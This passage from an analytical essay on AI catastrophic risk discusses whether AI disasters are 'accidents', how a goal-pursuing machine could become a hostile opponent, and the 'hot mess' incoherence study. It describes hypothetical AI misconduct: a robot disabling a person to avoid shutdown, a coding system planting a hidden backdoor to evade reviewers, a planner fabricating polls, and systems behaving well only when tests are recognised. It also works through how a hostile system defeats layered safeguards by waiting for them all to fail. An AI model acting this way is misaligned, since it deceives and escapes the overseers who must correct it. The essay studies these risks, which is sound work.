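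If Perrow is right, the operators of such a plant may be unable to foresee the particular sequence of events that causes an accident, but the people who decide to build it can foresee that some such sequence will occur. The same event could then be a mishap for the operators and the result of recklessness by the people who approved the plant. Perrow concluded that nobody should build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

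Dulac and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, because designers can also remove hazards, simplify the system or loosen the links between its parts. They add that designers can give a ship lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink it. If so, leaving out such safeguards is at least negligent. On either view, Krueger is right that developers cannot excuse themselves by saying they did not predict the exact failure.

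A laboratory might publicly estimate a 10 per cent chance that its system will cause a catastrophe, and build it anyway. The catastrophe would be unintended but hardly unexpected. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident in one place as unintended harm and in another as unexpected harm, and this case fits the first definition better. It would not be a mishap, and "negligence" is too weak a word because the laboratory knew the risk.

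Whether the laboratory is reckless depends on its reasons. A surgeon may be right to perform an operation that kills one patient in ten if the patient would otherwise die and has agreed to it. The laboratory might say that its rivals would build the system anyway, and that without its careful work the chance of catastrophe would be 15 per cent. That would be a serious defence if the figures were right. But the public, unlike the patient, has not agreed to the risk, and the laboratory came up with the figures itself and benefits if people believe them.

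The last case is a would-be dictator who builds an AI system to seize power but loses control of it, and it kills everyone. Bensinger classes this as an accident, arguing that a person's plans for the machine do not matter if he is completely unable to carry them out, and that events would look much the same as in other accidents. He is right about the extinction, which the dictator did not intend. But the dictator did intend a coup, and he is no more innocent than a terrorist whose bomb goes off early. The label could also mislead people who want to prevent such disasters, because a reliable method of controlling the machine would have prevented this accident but would also have given the dictator a machine that obeyed him.

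### The word and the responsibility

Byrnes proposed a test of how much of the dispute was about the word "accident". He suggested that Krueger take a text he disliked and replace "accident" throughout with a phrase meaning an incident that the people who ran the code did not specifically intend and desire. If Krueger still objected, he must be objecting to something other than the word. Krueger did still object, because he thought that writers who say "accident" often go on to reason as if they meant something unforeseeable, and that the new phrase wrongly assumes there is a single piece of code that somebody runs.

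Byrnes then described a catastrophe that is neither an accident nor misuse. Two countries are at war, and each has AI systems that do what its generals want. Together, the systems kill everyone, though neither side has to be a villain. Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse are not a good dichotomy for existential risk from AI. He still found Krueger's reading of "accident" bizarre, but promised to add a few words of explanation where the term might mislead. Such explanations are probably enough to settle the disagreement about wording.

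Such explanations would not settle who is responsible. The paperclip catastrophe would be an accident in the sense that the machine's makers did not intend it. Yet the companies whose chief executives signed the 2023 statement could hardly call it a mere mishap. The harder questions are how much risk a company may impose on people who have not agreed to it, and whether competition excuses the company's actions or only explains them.

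Leveson thinks accident investigations should not assign blame. She calls blame "the enemy of safety" because it makes people less open and encourages investigators to stop too early. One of her cases is the loss of a Milstar satellite in 1999. An engineer preparing the rocket's software had typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476, and the one colleague who checked the number missed the mistake. A week before launch, staff noticed odd readings and left messages about them, but the engineers who got the messages attributed the readings to an expected change. Blaming the engineer who mistyped the number would not have improved the checks or the handling of warnings.

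This advice is useful when there will be another rocket launch. After human extinction, nobody would be left to hold an inquiry or learn from it, so people have to judge responsibility earlier, while developers are still deciding what to build.

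## In what sense the machine would be a hostile agent

The people who built the paperclip maximiser never meant to kill anyone, but the machine acts on purpose. Yudkowsky could call such machines "hostile" and still say they do not hate us, because the word can mean at least four things.

### Hatred, indifference, conflict and opposition

Hatred means wanting someone to come to harm for its own sake. A neighbour who hates you will spend his own money to ruin your garden. The paperclip maximiser would not give up even one paperclip to make people suffer, because their suffering does not itself produce paperclips.

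Indifference means giving somebody's welfare no weight either way. A builder who drains a pond may not think about the frogs at all. The paperclip maximiser is just as indifferent to human welfare, but it pays close attention to human behaviour, as a burglar studies a household's habits, because people own the mines and know how to switch it off.

Two parties have a conflict of interest when they cannot both get what they want. They need not dislike each other or even know about each other. For example, two families can bid for the same house through estate agents and never meet.

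Deliberate opposition means working out how somebody will try to stop you and choosing actions that defeat the attempt. It doesn't require ill will, since a chess player can do this to a friend. Here, a hostile agent is a system that knowingly acts against what people want and works around their resistance, with or without ill will. The paperclip maximiser is a hostile agent in this sense, even though it doesn't hate anyone.

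A hostile agent might even mean well, working against the people it serves while believing it is on their side. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), imagines an AI system that helps to plan a new city. The system decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It knows that most people would dislike this, but believes they would agree "if they knew better", so it fabricates polls that show public support and hides the complaints.

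An observer can check whether something finds its way around obstacles without settling whether it has a mind. This matters because some people will object that a machine cannot oppose anybody, since it has no mind. The psychologist William James illustrated the difference with iron filings and Romeo. If somebody puts a card between the filings and a magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If somebody builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo finds a way over or round it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, similarly defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, without assuming anything about whether the system is conscious.

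### Aim, means, side effect or obstacle

Philosophers distinguish what an agent intends from what it merely foresees. In a standard example, two pilots bomb an enemy city. One wants to kill civilians so that the enemy will lose heart and surrender. The other wants to destroy an arms factory, and expects the bombs to kill just as many civilians who live nearby. If all the civilians turn out to have been away, the first pilot's plan has failed, but the second's has still worked.

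We can ask the same question about the paperclip maximiser. If people somehow survived, would its plan have failed?

Killing people is certainly not its aim, since its score counts only paperclips.

Deaths could be a foreseen side effect. For example, the machine might dig up farmland for ore, knowing that people would starve. It would lose nothing if they found another source of food.

Yudkowsky's line about having another use for your atoms suggests that the machine could use people's bodies as a means to its goal. The machine needs the material, and people cannot survive without it.

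Finally, people could be an obstacle, because they might switch the machine off, bomb its factories or build a rival. The machine would then need them to stop interfering, and killing them is one way to make sure they do.

Some rough arithmetic shows which motive matters most. An adult's body contains about 4 grams of iron, so at a gram per paperclip, 8 billion people would provide at most 32 billion paperclips. The Earth's iron would provide about 2 × 10²⁷. Suppose people had only a one-in-a-million chance of stopping the machine before it used any of that iron. Removing that chance would be worth, on average,

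0.000001 × 2 × 10²⁷ = 2 × 10²¹ paperclips

which is about 60 billion times as many as their bodies would provide. A maximiser would still take the iron in their bodies in the end, but it would have moved against people long before that, because of what they might do. The famous line about atoms therefore describes the weaker of the two motives, and makes the machine sound less like an opponent than it would be.

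The machine could keep people from getting in its way without killing them, by deceiving them, confining them or making itself impossible to switch off. If one of these took fewer resources than killing everyone, people might live until the machine mined their farmland, and their deaths would then be a side effect of the mining after all.

A machine that poisoned people to keep them away from its off switch could not be excused on the grounds that it intended only to stop them interfering, not to kill them. Philosophers know this excuse from a story about potholers trapped in a flooding cave because a fat man is stuck in the entrance. If they used a stick of dynamite to clear the way, they might claim that they intended only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Hardly anyone accepts this, because blowing a man to pieces is too close to killing him. If the machine instead jammed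 people's radios and some of them died because no ambulance came, their deaths would be a side effect.

The distinction also helps predict what the machine would do if people survived. It would carry on mining if the harm had been a side effect, but if it had been trying to remove them as an obstacle and they could still reach the off switch, it would try another way to remove them.

### Machines without a wish to dominate

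*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, argues that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them gain social dominance and have children. But intelligence only serves the goals an animal already has, and it no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals we set.

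This is a good argument against Hollywood's portrayal of hostile AI, but it does not apply to the paperclip maximiser, which has no wish to dominate anyone and would leave us alone if we had no iron and could not switch it off. The AI supply-chain manager in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also would not need to want power as a person might, since it resists shutdown at busy times only to keep goods moving.

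Russell made the point to LeCun and Zador in a Facebook debate, reproduced in the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a chance, however small, that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. The robot needs no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct to reach that conclusion.

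LeCun and Zador did not dispute the logic of this little model. They disputed whether real robots would resemble it, and a slightly larger model shows what the three of them disagreed about. Let the robot score 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and let *q* be the chance that the person switches it off. If it presses the button, there is a chance *r* that other people retaliate and destroy it before it delivers the coffee. The designers also subtract a penalty *c* for harming anyone. The robot's expected score is 1 − q if it leaves the person alone and 1 − r − c if it presses the button, so it presses the button when

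r + c < q

Russell's robot faces no risk of retaliation and no penalty, so *r* and *c* are both zero and it presses the button however small *q* is. If *q* is one in 100, either a 2 per cent risk of retaliation or a penalty of 0.02 is enough to stop it.

Zador's reply was about *r*. He argued that people would fight back, or would build guard robots at least as well armed as the coffee robots. A robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have endless other ways to protect itself, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He compared killing people to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is a correct solution but not a natural one. Russell answered that we also want to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. A robot that used the force field would spare people's lives, but it would still be deliberately opposing them.

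LeCun's reply was about *c*. Like Pinker, he thought that competent designers would include such a penalty, just as they would put brakes in a car. He added that designers can change a machine's objectives directly, which parents and lawmakers cannot do with people, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power. He concluded that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such".

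LeCun's answer is stronger than Zador's, because the penalty stays the same as the machine becomes more capable, while the risk of retaliation shrinks. But designers would have to get the penalty into the machine's goal, which is the step that failed in the bucket and keys examples. The penalty would also have to be large compared with what the machine could gain, so one that outweighs the value of a cup of coffee may not outweigh the value of 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips.

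LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are weaker drives than hardwired ones, since orangutans, which live alone, show no urge to dominate. But this may be because orangutans don't plan far enough ahead. People with diabetes have no instinct to seek insulin, yet they will go to great lengths to get it because their lives depend on it.

*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, described confusion "thick in the air" during the exchange. Much of it arose because Russell was showing which plan is best in one model, while Zador was asking how often such a plan would be best. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, gave the clearest summary of the dispute. He said it was about whether people can solve the problem of machines with the wrong values, and suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance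 of success while Russell would not.

The evolutionary argument also looks weaker now than it did in 2019. AI systems do not go through natural selection, but training is also a selection process, and Shah and colleagues think it is likely to reinforce habits such as acquiring resources and hiding bad behaviour from the people who judge it. Language models also learn from the writing of humans, who did evolve, and much of that writing expresses ambition and resentment. Hatred is therefore harder to rule out in a machine that has learned to imitate us than in a paperclip maximiser, which lacks it by definition.

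### Damage that resists repair

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) makes the clearest case for treating the machine as an opponent. A capable system that sought power would try, in sophisticated ways, to defeat the people who wanted to stop it. He contrasts this with plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, where the damage may be terrible but is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to avoid the cleaners.

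Carlsmith mentions pathogens and computer viruses as closer comparisons. Bacteria in a sense work around our efforts by evolving resistance to antibiotics, but they do so without foresight, after the drug has killed most of them. A planner can anticipate the drug before anyone has made it, and can stay hidden until ready to act.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, add oil spills to the comparison and call power-seeking AI systems "uniquely adversarial". Being adversarial is unusual for a technology, but burglars, spies and armies also study our defences and look for gaps, and people have long experience of dealing with them. An AI opponent would be new because it would have emerged from a product nobody meant to be an opponent, and because it might be cleverer than the people defending against it.

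Carlsmith argues that a system that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't try to keep that power when people step in. With such a system, he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem before it threatened humanity. If he is right, a bad accident becomes a catastrophe when the system works against the people trying to stop it. Wiener's war machine is an exception because it has nuclear weapons from the start.

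### An accident for the developers and a plan for the machine

We can now ask separately whether people intended the harm and whether the machine acted knowingly against its victims. The table has one case for each combination of answers.

| | The machine does not knowingly act against its victims | The machine knowingly acts against its victims |
|---|---|---|
| **People do not intend the harm** | An AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs repair | A paperclip maximiser disables everyone who might switch it off |
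| **People intend the harm** | A hacker tells an AI system that he is testing his own company's computers, and uses the code it writes to attack a hospital | A ruler orders an obedient AI system to overthrow a parliament, and it plans the coup |

The power grid example comes from Shah and colleagues, who use it to illustrate a mistake. The coup example resembles what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call a misuse catastrophe. An AGI that reliably did what its owners wanted would give them more power than any existing technology, and they might use it to take control secretly or to manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders. An AGI used this way would be hostile to everyone else even though it was perfectly aligned with its owners.

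Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that preventing the paperclip catastrophe could make a coup easier. An AGI that developers fail to align may disempower humanity for its own reasons, but if they succeed in aligning it, whoever controls it may use it to do the same. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this a trade-off rather than an inescapable dilemma, since some ways of making systems safer need not help would-be dictators.

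The paperclip maximiser's place in the table also shows why the argument over "accident" was so hard to settle. The same event can be an accident for one party and deliberate for another, because each party has its own intentions. If a keeper forgets to lock a cage and a chimpanzee climbs out, the escape is an accident for the zoo even though the chimpanzee meant to leave.

Shah and colleagues describe a scenario in which developers at a software company train a system to write code and reward it according to how many of its changes the company uses. They want good code, but the system learns the goal of getting its changes accepted. As they come to trust it, they give it more permissions and watch it less closely. It then submits a change with a hidden weakness that will later let it install code without anyone's approval. The developers would be horrified, because they had only chosen a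 careless measure of good work, but the system planted the weakness on purpose because its overseers could otherwise reject its changes.

An investigator would have to explain both how the system got its goal and how it got past its overseers. Better rewards might have kept it from getting the goal, but they would be little help once it had the goal and was looking for a way around the company's checks.

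The case of the would-be dictator whose machine escapes and kills everyone belongs in two places in the table. He intended the coup, which the machine at first helped him plan, but only the machine intended the escape and the killings.

### Where published schemes put the machine

Shah and colleagues sort risks by who the adversary is, because different adversaries need different defences. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system, which "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent. Mistakes have no adversary. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations or systems interact, and changing the conduct of any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

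The paperclip maximiser clearly counts as misaligned, but so do many systems that nobody would call hostile, because Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a very broad sense. A system "knows" about a harm if the reason for the harm lies somewhere in the system or its training, even if the system could not put that reason into words. A loan program biased against minority groups therefore counts as misaligned, and so does a chatbot that flatters its users. But if a system jokes about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral, they class this as a mistake, because the reason the joke hurts lies outside the system.

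This broad sense suits developers, who can look for such problems by examining the system itself, without knowing where people will use it. But we could identify many misaligned systems and still know little about how many of them would fight back. The paper's narrower term, deceptive alignment, is much closer to the paperclip story. A deceptively aligned system pursues a long-term goal that differs from what people want, knows that it differs, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it.

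The scheme also has a gap, because Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent. If a company ordered its own obedient system to seize power, the result would be neither. They acknowledge that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything.

Two years earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had classified catastrophes differently, by whether their causes were intentional (malicious use), environmental (races between companies or countries), accidental (poor safety practices within an organisation) or internal (AI systems that slip out of control). On this scheme the paperclip catastrophe counts as internal rather than accidental. But the machine may have the wrong goal because a laboratory was careless, so the cause looks accidental or internal depending on how far back we look. Hendrycks and colleagues described a similar chain of causes,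 in which a race can lead a company to neglect safety and then lose control of a powerful system.

Official documents mostly classify the outcome and leave intent aside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. It places this under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains malfunctions as cases where systems fail or operate outside their intended parameters. "Malfunction" is an odd word for a machine that pursues its goal with complete success, and even odder for another case in the same chapter, in which somebody deliberately designs or instructs a system to undermine human control.

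The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates active loss of control, where a system undermines its overseers, from passive loss of control, where people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually stop being in charge, even if nothing opposes them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also uses "loss of control" for everything from a system that quickly copies itself out of a company's computers to a slow loss of human influence.

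The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a separate category of risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks under the code: loss of control, harmful manipulation, offensive hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A provider therefore doesn't need to decide whether loss of control would be a malfunction or an attack before assessing it.

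California's SB 53 comes closest to recognising that a machine might act with intent. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or causes property losses above $1 billion. The ways a model could contribute include evading the control of its developer or user, and doing something without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

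That wording lets lawmakers avoid deciding whether a machine can commit a crime. But murder and theft normally require intent, so anyone applying the clause may still have to ask what a person who behaved like the model would have intended.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists loss of control that results in injury or major property damage separately from a model "deliberately evading developer safeguards". In that summary, only loss of control has to cause harm to count as an incident. This makes sense because a model that evades one safeguard without doing any damage may still try to evade the next.

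Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, complains that policymakers have to act on loss of control without a shared understanding of the term. A vague term does little harm in a list of things to assess, but it can do a lot of harm when engineers calculate whether their safeguards will hold.

### What opposition does to the arithmetic of safety

Suppose a system has three safeguards, and each fails on one task in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on

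0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

of tasks, or one in a million. Companies commonly rely on several layers of protection in this way because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable.

Suppose the system has a random fault that makes it do something dangerous on one task in 1,000. The fault causes harm only if it occurs on a task where all three safeguards fail. Over a million tasks, the chance of harm is about one in 1,000.

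Replace the faulty system with a hostile one that can tell when the safeguards have failed. It behaves perfectly until all three are down, and then acts. Over a million tasks, the chance that it gets at least one such opportunity is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The safeguards are as reliable as before, but harm is now more than 600 times as likely. The one-in-a-million figure is still correct for a task picked at random, but not for a system that chooses when to act.

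Multiplying the three numbers can mislead engineers even when nobody is working against them. The full calculation for safeguards A, B and C is

P(all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails) × P(C fails | A and B fail)

and the second and third terms equal 0.01 only if the failures have nothing to do with one another. Three backup generators in the same basement will all stop in a flood. If some shared cause disables all three safeguards on one task in 10,000, they fail together at least 100 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests. Engineers can search for shared causes and remove the ones they find. A hostile system can search for them too, and needs only one that the engineers missed.

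A hostile system can still be beaten. If it can't tell a working safeguard from a broken one, it has to guess, and each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past all three safeguards and a high chance of exposing the system. The danger therefore depends on what the system knows and how long it will wait, and engineers can't learn either by measuring how often each safeguard fails.

Opposition also affects what developers can learn from tests. A random fault should turn up in a realistic test about as often as in use, but a hostile system that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although the ability to recognise tests does not make a model hostile.

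Shah and colleagues therefore plan differently for the two kinds of failure. When there is no adversary, they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well for an AI system's mistakes as for human ones. For misalignment, they borrow an approach from computer security and treat the system as an untrusted insider, as a bank might treat a cashier who could be working for thieves.

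Suspicion also has drawbacks. A company that prepares only for a cunning enemy may overlook the worn-out power line, and extra precautions make a harmless system slower and more expensive to use. How much suspicion is justified depends partly on whether AI systems, when they fail, find ways around obstacles as Romeo does or are stopped by them like the iron filings.

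## Whether AI failures are coherent or erratic

A paperclip maximiser would fail people in the same way every time, because everything it did would serve one goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher now at Anthropic, doubts that highly intelligent machines would be so consistent. In 2023 he proposed a "hot mess" theory that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, meaning that their actions fit a single set of goals less well. Humans are the most intelligent creatures we know, and they break resolutions, change their minds and want things that conflict. If he is right, an AI disaster would probably look more like an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

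He tested the theory by asking a small group of scientists he knew for their opinions. Four of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence. He did not tell the raters his hypothesis or ask anyone to judge both qualities, as Hägele, Gema and colleagues explain in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). Among living creatures, AI models and organisations, the entries ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent.

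Eleven people's opinions are weak evidence, especially as the raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Their instructions also combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does very well by the first measure because it does only one thing. The survey may therefore have measured how easily an entity's behaviour can be summarised.

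### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave AI models the same task many times and checked whether the failures repeated themselves. Their method splits error into two parts, as one might with a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy has a bias, and one that gives a different reading each time has variance. In symbols,

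error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

where bias is the gap between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. An incoherence of 0 means that the system makes the same mistake every time. An incoherence of 1 means that its answers are right on average and all the error comes from scatter.

Suppose a scale has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, and the manufacturer then improves it.

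| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| After | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Incoherence has quadrupled, although the total error has fallen to a tenth of what it was. The readings are also steadier, with the variance down from 1 to 0.4. A system can therefore become "more incoherent" in this sense while becoming less erratic.

The measure has another odd property when a task can only pass or fail, as in programming tests. Let a pass score 1 and a failure 0, and let *p* be the share of runs that pass. The error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so

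incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

An agent that passes a test in 3 of 30 runs has an incoherence of 0.1 on that test, and one that passes in 24 of 30 has an incoherence of 0.8. As an agent gets better at a test, its incoherence on that test automatically rises, until it never fails and there is no error left to divide.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues did the research in summer 2025, mostly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. All of these models can write out a chain of reasoning before answering. The tasks were graduate-level science questions, 5,700 multiple-choice questions on many subjects, 500 programming tasks, and questions about the models' own attitudes, such as how they view being disconnected. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times.

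The clearest result is that errors became more incoherent on every kind of task as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer-than-median attempts with shorter ones at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. Increasing the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer, slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts.

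In one example, Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected and switched between the two available answers in almost every sample. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most variable in their data, so it is an extreme case rather than a typical one.

Model size had no consistent effect on how incoherent errors were. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than smaller models' on questions that needed little reasoning, but more incoherent on questions that needed the most. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

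The way incoherence is calculated may explain part of this. A larger model that improves on hard questions turns some constant failures into occasional ones, which raises incoherence. Improving on easy questions lowers incoherence, because it removes occasional failures and leaves the few questions that the model always gets wrong. Both effects can occur whether or not the model is pursuing a goal.

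Hägele and colleagues also made errors more coherent by averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, up to 32 at a time. The variance fell roughly in proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. But this works only when somebody can collect all the answers before acting on any of them, so it can't help after an agent has already deleted a database.

### Imitating an optimiser

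Hägele and colleagues then tested the idea of a goal-pursuing machine more directly, by training small models to imitate one. The task was to reach the lowest point of a four-dimensional mathematical bowl that curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. An ordinary program generated 20,000 downhill walks, each with 4,096 steps of fixed length. The models, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned from these walks to predict the next step from the current position. The researchers then ran each model from 4,096 starting points for 2,048 steps, using only its own predictions, so each step began where the last one ended.

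Incoherence rose as the walks went on. Small models soon lost the path and stopped making progress, which limited how much their results could vary. Larger models followed it for longer, and their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

One critic objects that the small models missed the bottom because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. Also, every walk in the training data led to the right place, so the models had no wrong goal to learn, unlike the agent that collected useless keys. The experiment shows how well models can follow a goal that the examples make clear, but not how often training teaches the wrong one.

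### The industrial accident

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They regard their results as some evidence that future failures may look more like this than like the coherent pursuit of goals "that were not trained for". That qualification matters for the paperclip story because a model could still coherently pursue a poor objective that it was trained for. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between the training objective and what the developers intended. They worry that as models become more capable, the first gap and the variance will both shrink towards zero, leaving the second gap to dominate wherever developers have chosen a poor objective.

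Even taken at face value, the study counts mainly against Yudkowsky's squiggles, in which training produces a goal that nobody chose. It is much less reassuring about a machine that developers mistakenly reward for making paperclips. Hägele and colleagues likewise recommend more research on badly chosen objectives.

Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect incoherence, which is that language models are not naturally optimisers and systems that steadily optimise a fixed goal make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, LessWrong member RobertM replies by quoting Claude Opus 4.5's answer that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic, yet training produces both. Thorstad's objection to counting arguments for power-seeking applies here too. Developers are also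 trying hard to build systems that finish long projects.

### What a high share of variance can hide

RobertM's main complaint is that incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would have an incoherence of almost 1, and he sees no reason to infer that such a model would not coherently work against him. Even if nearly all of a model's errors were random, the few that weren't could be practice for something much more harmful.

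The tasks could not have revealed a hostile system that was waiting for the safeguards to fail. Each multiple-choice question and programming task had a known right answer, and a model had no obvious reason to conceal anything. A hostile system would make only ordinary mistakes in tests like these, so its errors could look erratic and harmless. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs well-defined targets, and that this limits what it can measure about open-ended goals and hidden objectives. The questions about the models' attitudes are more relevant to hidden objectives, but they record only a model's answers about what it would do.

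One of the study's authors replied to RobertM that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. The study had measured only whether errors are consistent from one sample to the next, not whether the errors within a single run fit together. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence" instead. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence.

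A system can be erratic across many runs but coherent within each one. It might adopt a new goal whenever somebody starts it, perhaps paperclips on Monday and staples on Tuesday, and pursue that goal relentlessly until somebody stops it. Across many runs it would look like a hot mess, but a single run could be enough to destroy us. A commenter who partly defended the study thought a system like this would be unstable, because if it forgot what it was doing yesterday, it might choose another goal today and get nowhere. But an agent that keeps its goals and plans in a file, as language agents do, need not forget them.

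Varied behaviour can also be good strategy. Another commenter pointed out that optimal players of many games choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, opponents can exploit a player who always chooses rock. The measure would count these random moves as noise.

The partial defender still thought the study had asked a good question. If AI systems became generally capable while their goals stayed wrong, we would expect their failures to be competent and repetitive, like those of the agents that kept heading for the corner where the cheese used to be. Failures that differ from run to run are some evidence against that picture. He is right that they count against it, and that they are "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems.

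Even the result about length may have little to do with how models pursue goals. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short chain of reasoning can plausibly support only one or two answers to many questions, while a long chain can support several. Answers would then vary more after long reasoning because of the questions, regardless of who answered them. A commenter on RobertM's post thought the result was to be expected because everyone makes more slips on harder tasks, but there is no reason for wrong goals to become more common too, so the share of error that comes from slips should rise.

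"Slips" also covers several problems with different remedies. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records despite a warning not to. It may have read the warning at the start and lost track of it over hours of work, or never opened the file containing it. It may also have known about the warning but cared more about finishing. Any of these could happen in only some runs, which would add to the variance. An investigator could begin to separate them by repeating the warning just before the deletion. Forgetting would be a likely explanation if the agent then stopped. If it carried on, the more worrying possibility would be that it cared more about finishing than about the warning.

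Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, adds a failure that builds up gradually. An organisation tests a model once, then updates it repeatedly, and its answers drift away from the truth in one direction while still agreeing with one another. Kinne, who works on research risk and compliance at Harvard, objects to using the study to tell organisations to prepare for accidents instead of wrong goals. She founded a company that has a method for detecting such drift, so she has an interest in the problem. The method of Hägele and colleagues would record the drift as bias if somebody had the right answers for comparison, but in everyday use people often ask a model a question because they don't know the answer.

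### Later models

The models that Hägele and colleagues tested are now well over a year old. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, is the closest thing to a follow-up on newer systems. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model did 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks, five times each. If an agent passes a task in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². Always passing or always failing scores 1, and passing three times out of five scores 0.04.

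Consistency remained low even in the newest models, although accuracy had improved a great deal. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to do a task. That fits the hot mess theory, but a model that fails every time also scores as perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues did not separate bias from variance, and they warn that an agent can be perfectly consistent while pursuing goals its user does not share.

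Another set of repeated runs shows how much the answer depends on task difficulty. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of them every time, so half of its apparent successes were unreliable. The other 63 tasks, which it never passed, account for about nine-tenths of its failed runs. By the pass-or-fail formula, its incoherence would be no more than about 0.04. That low score doesn't show that the agent was steadily pursuing a wrong goal, since the tasks may have been too hard for it.

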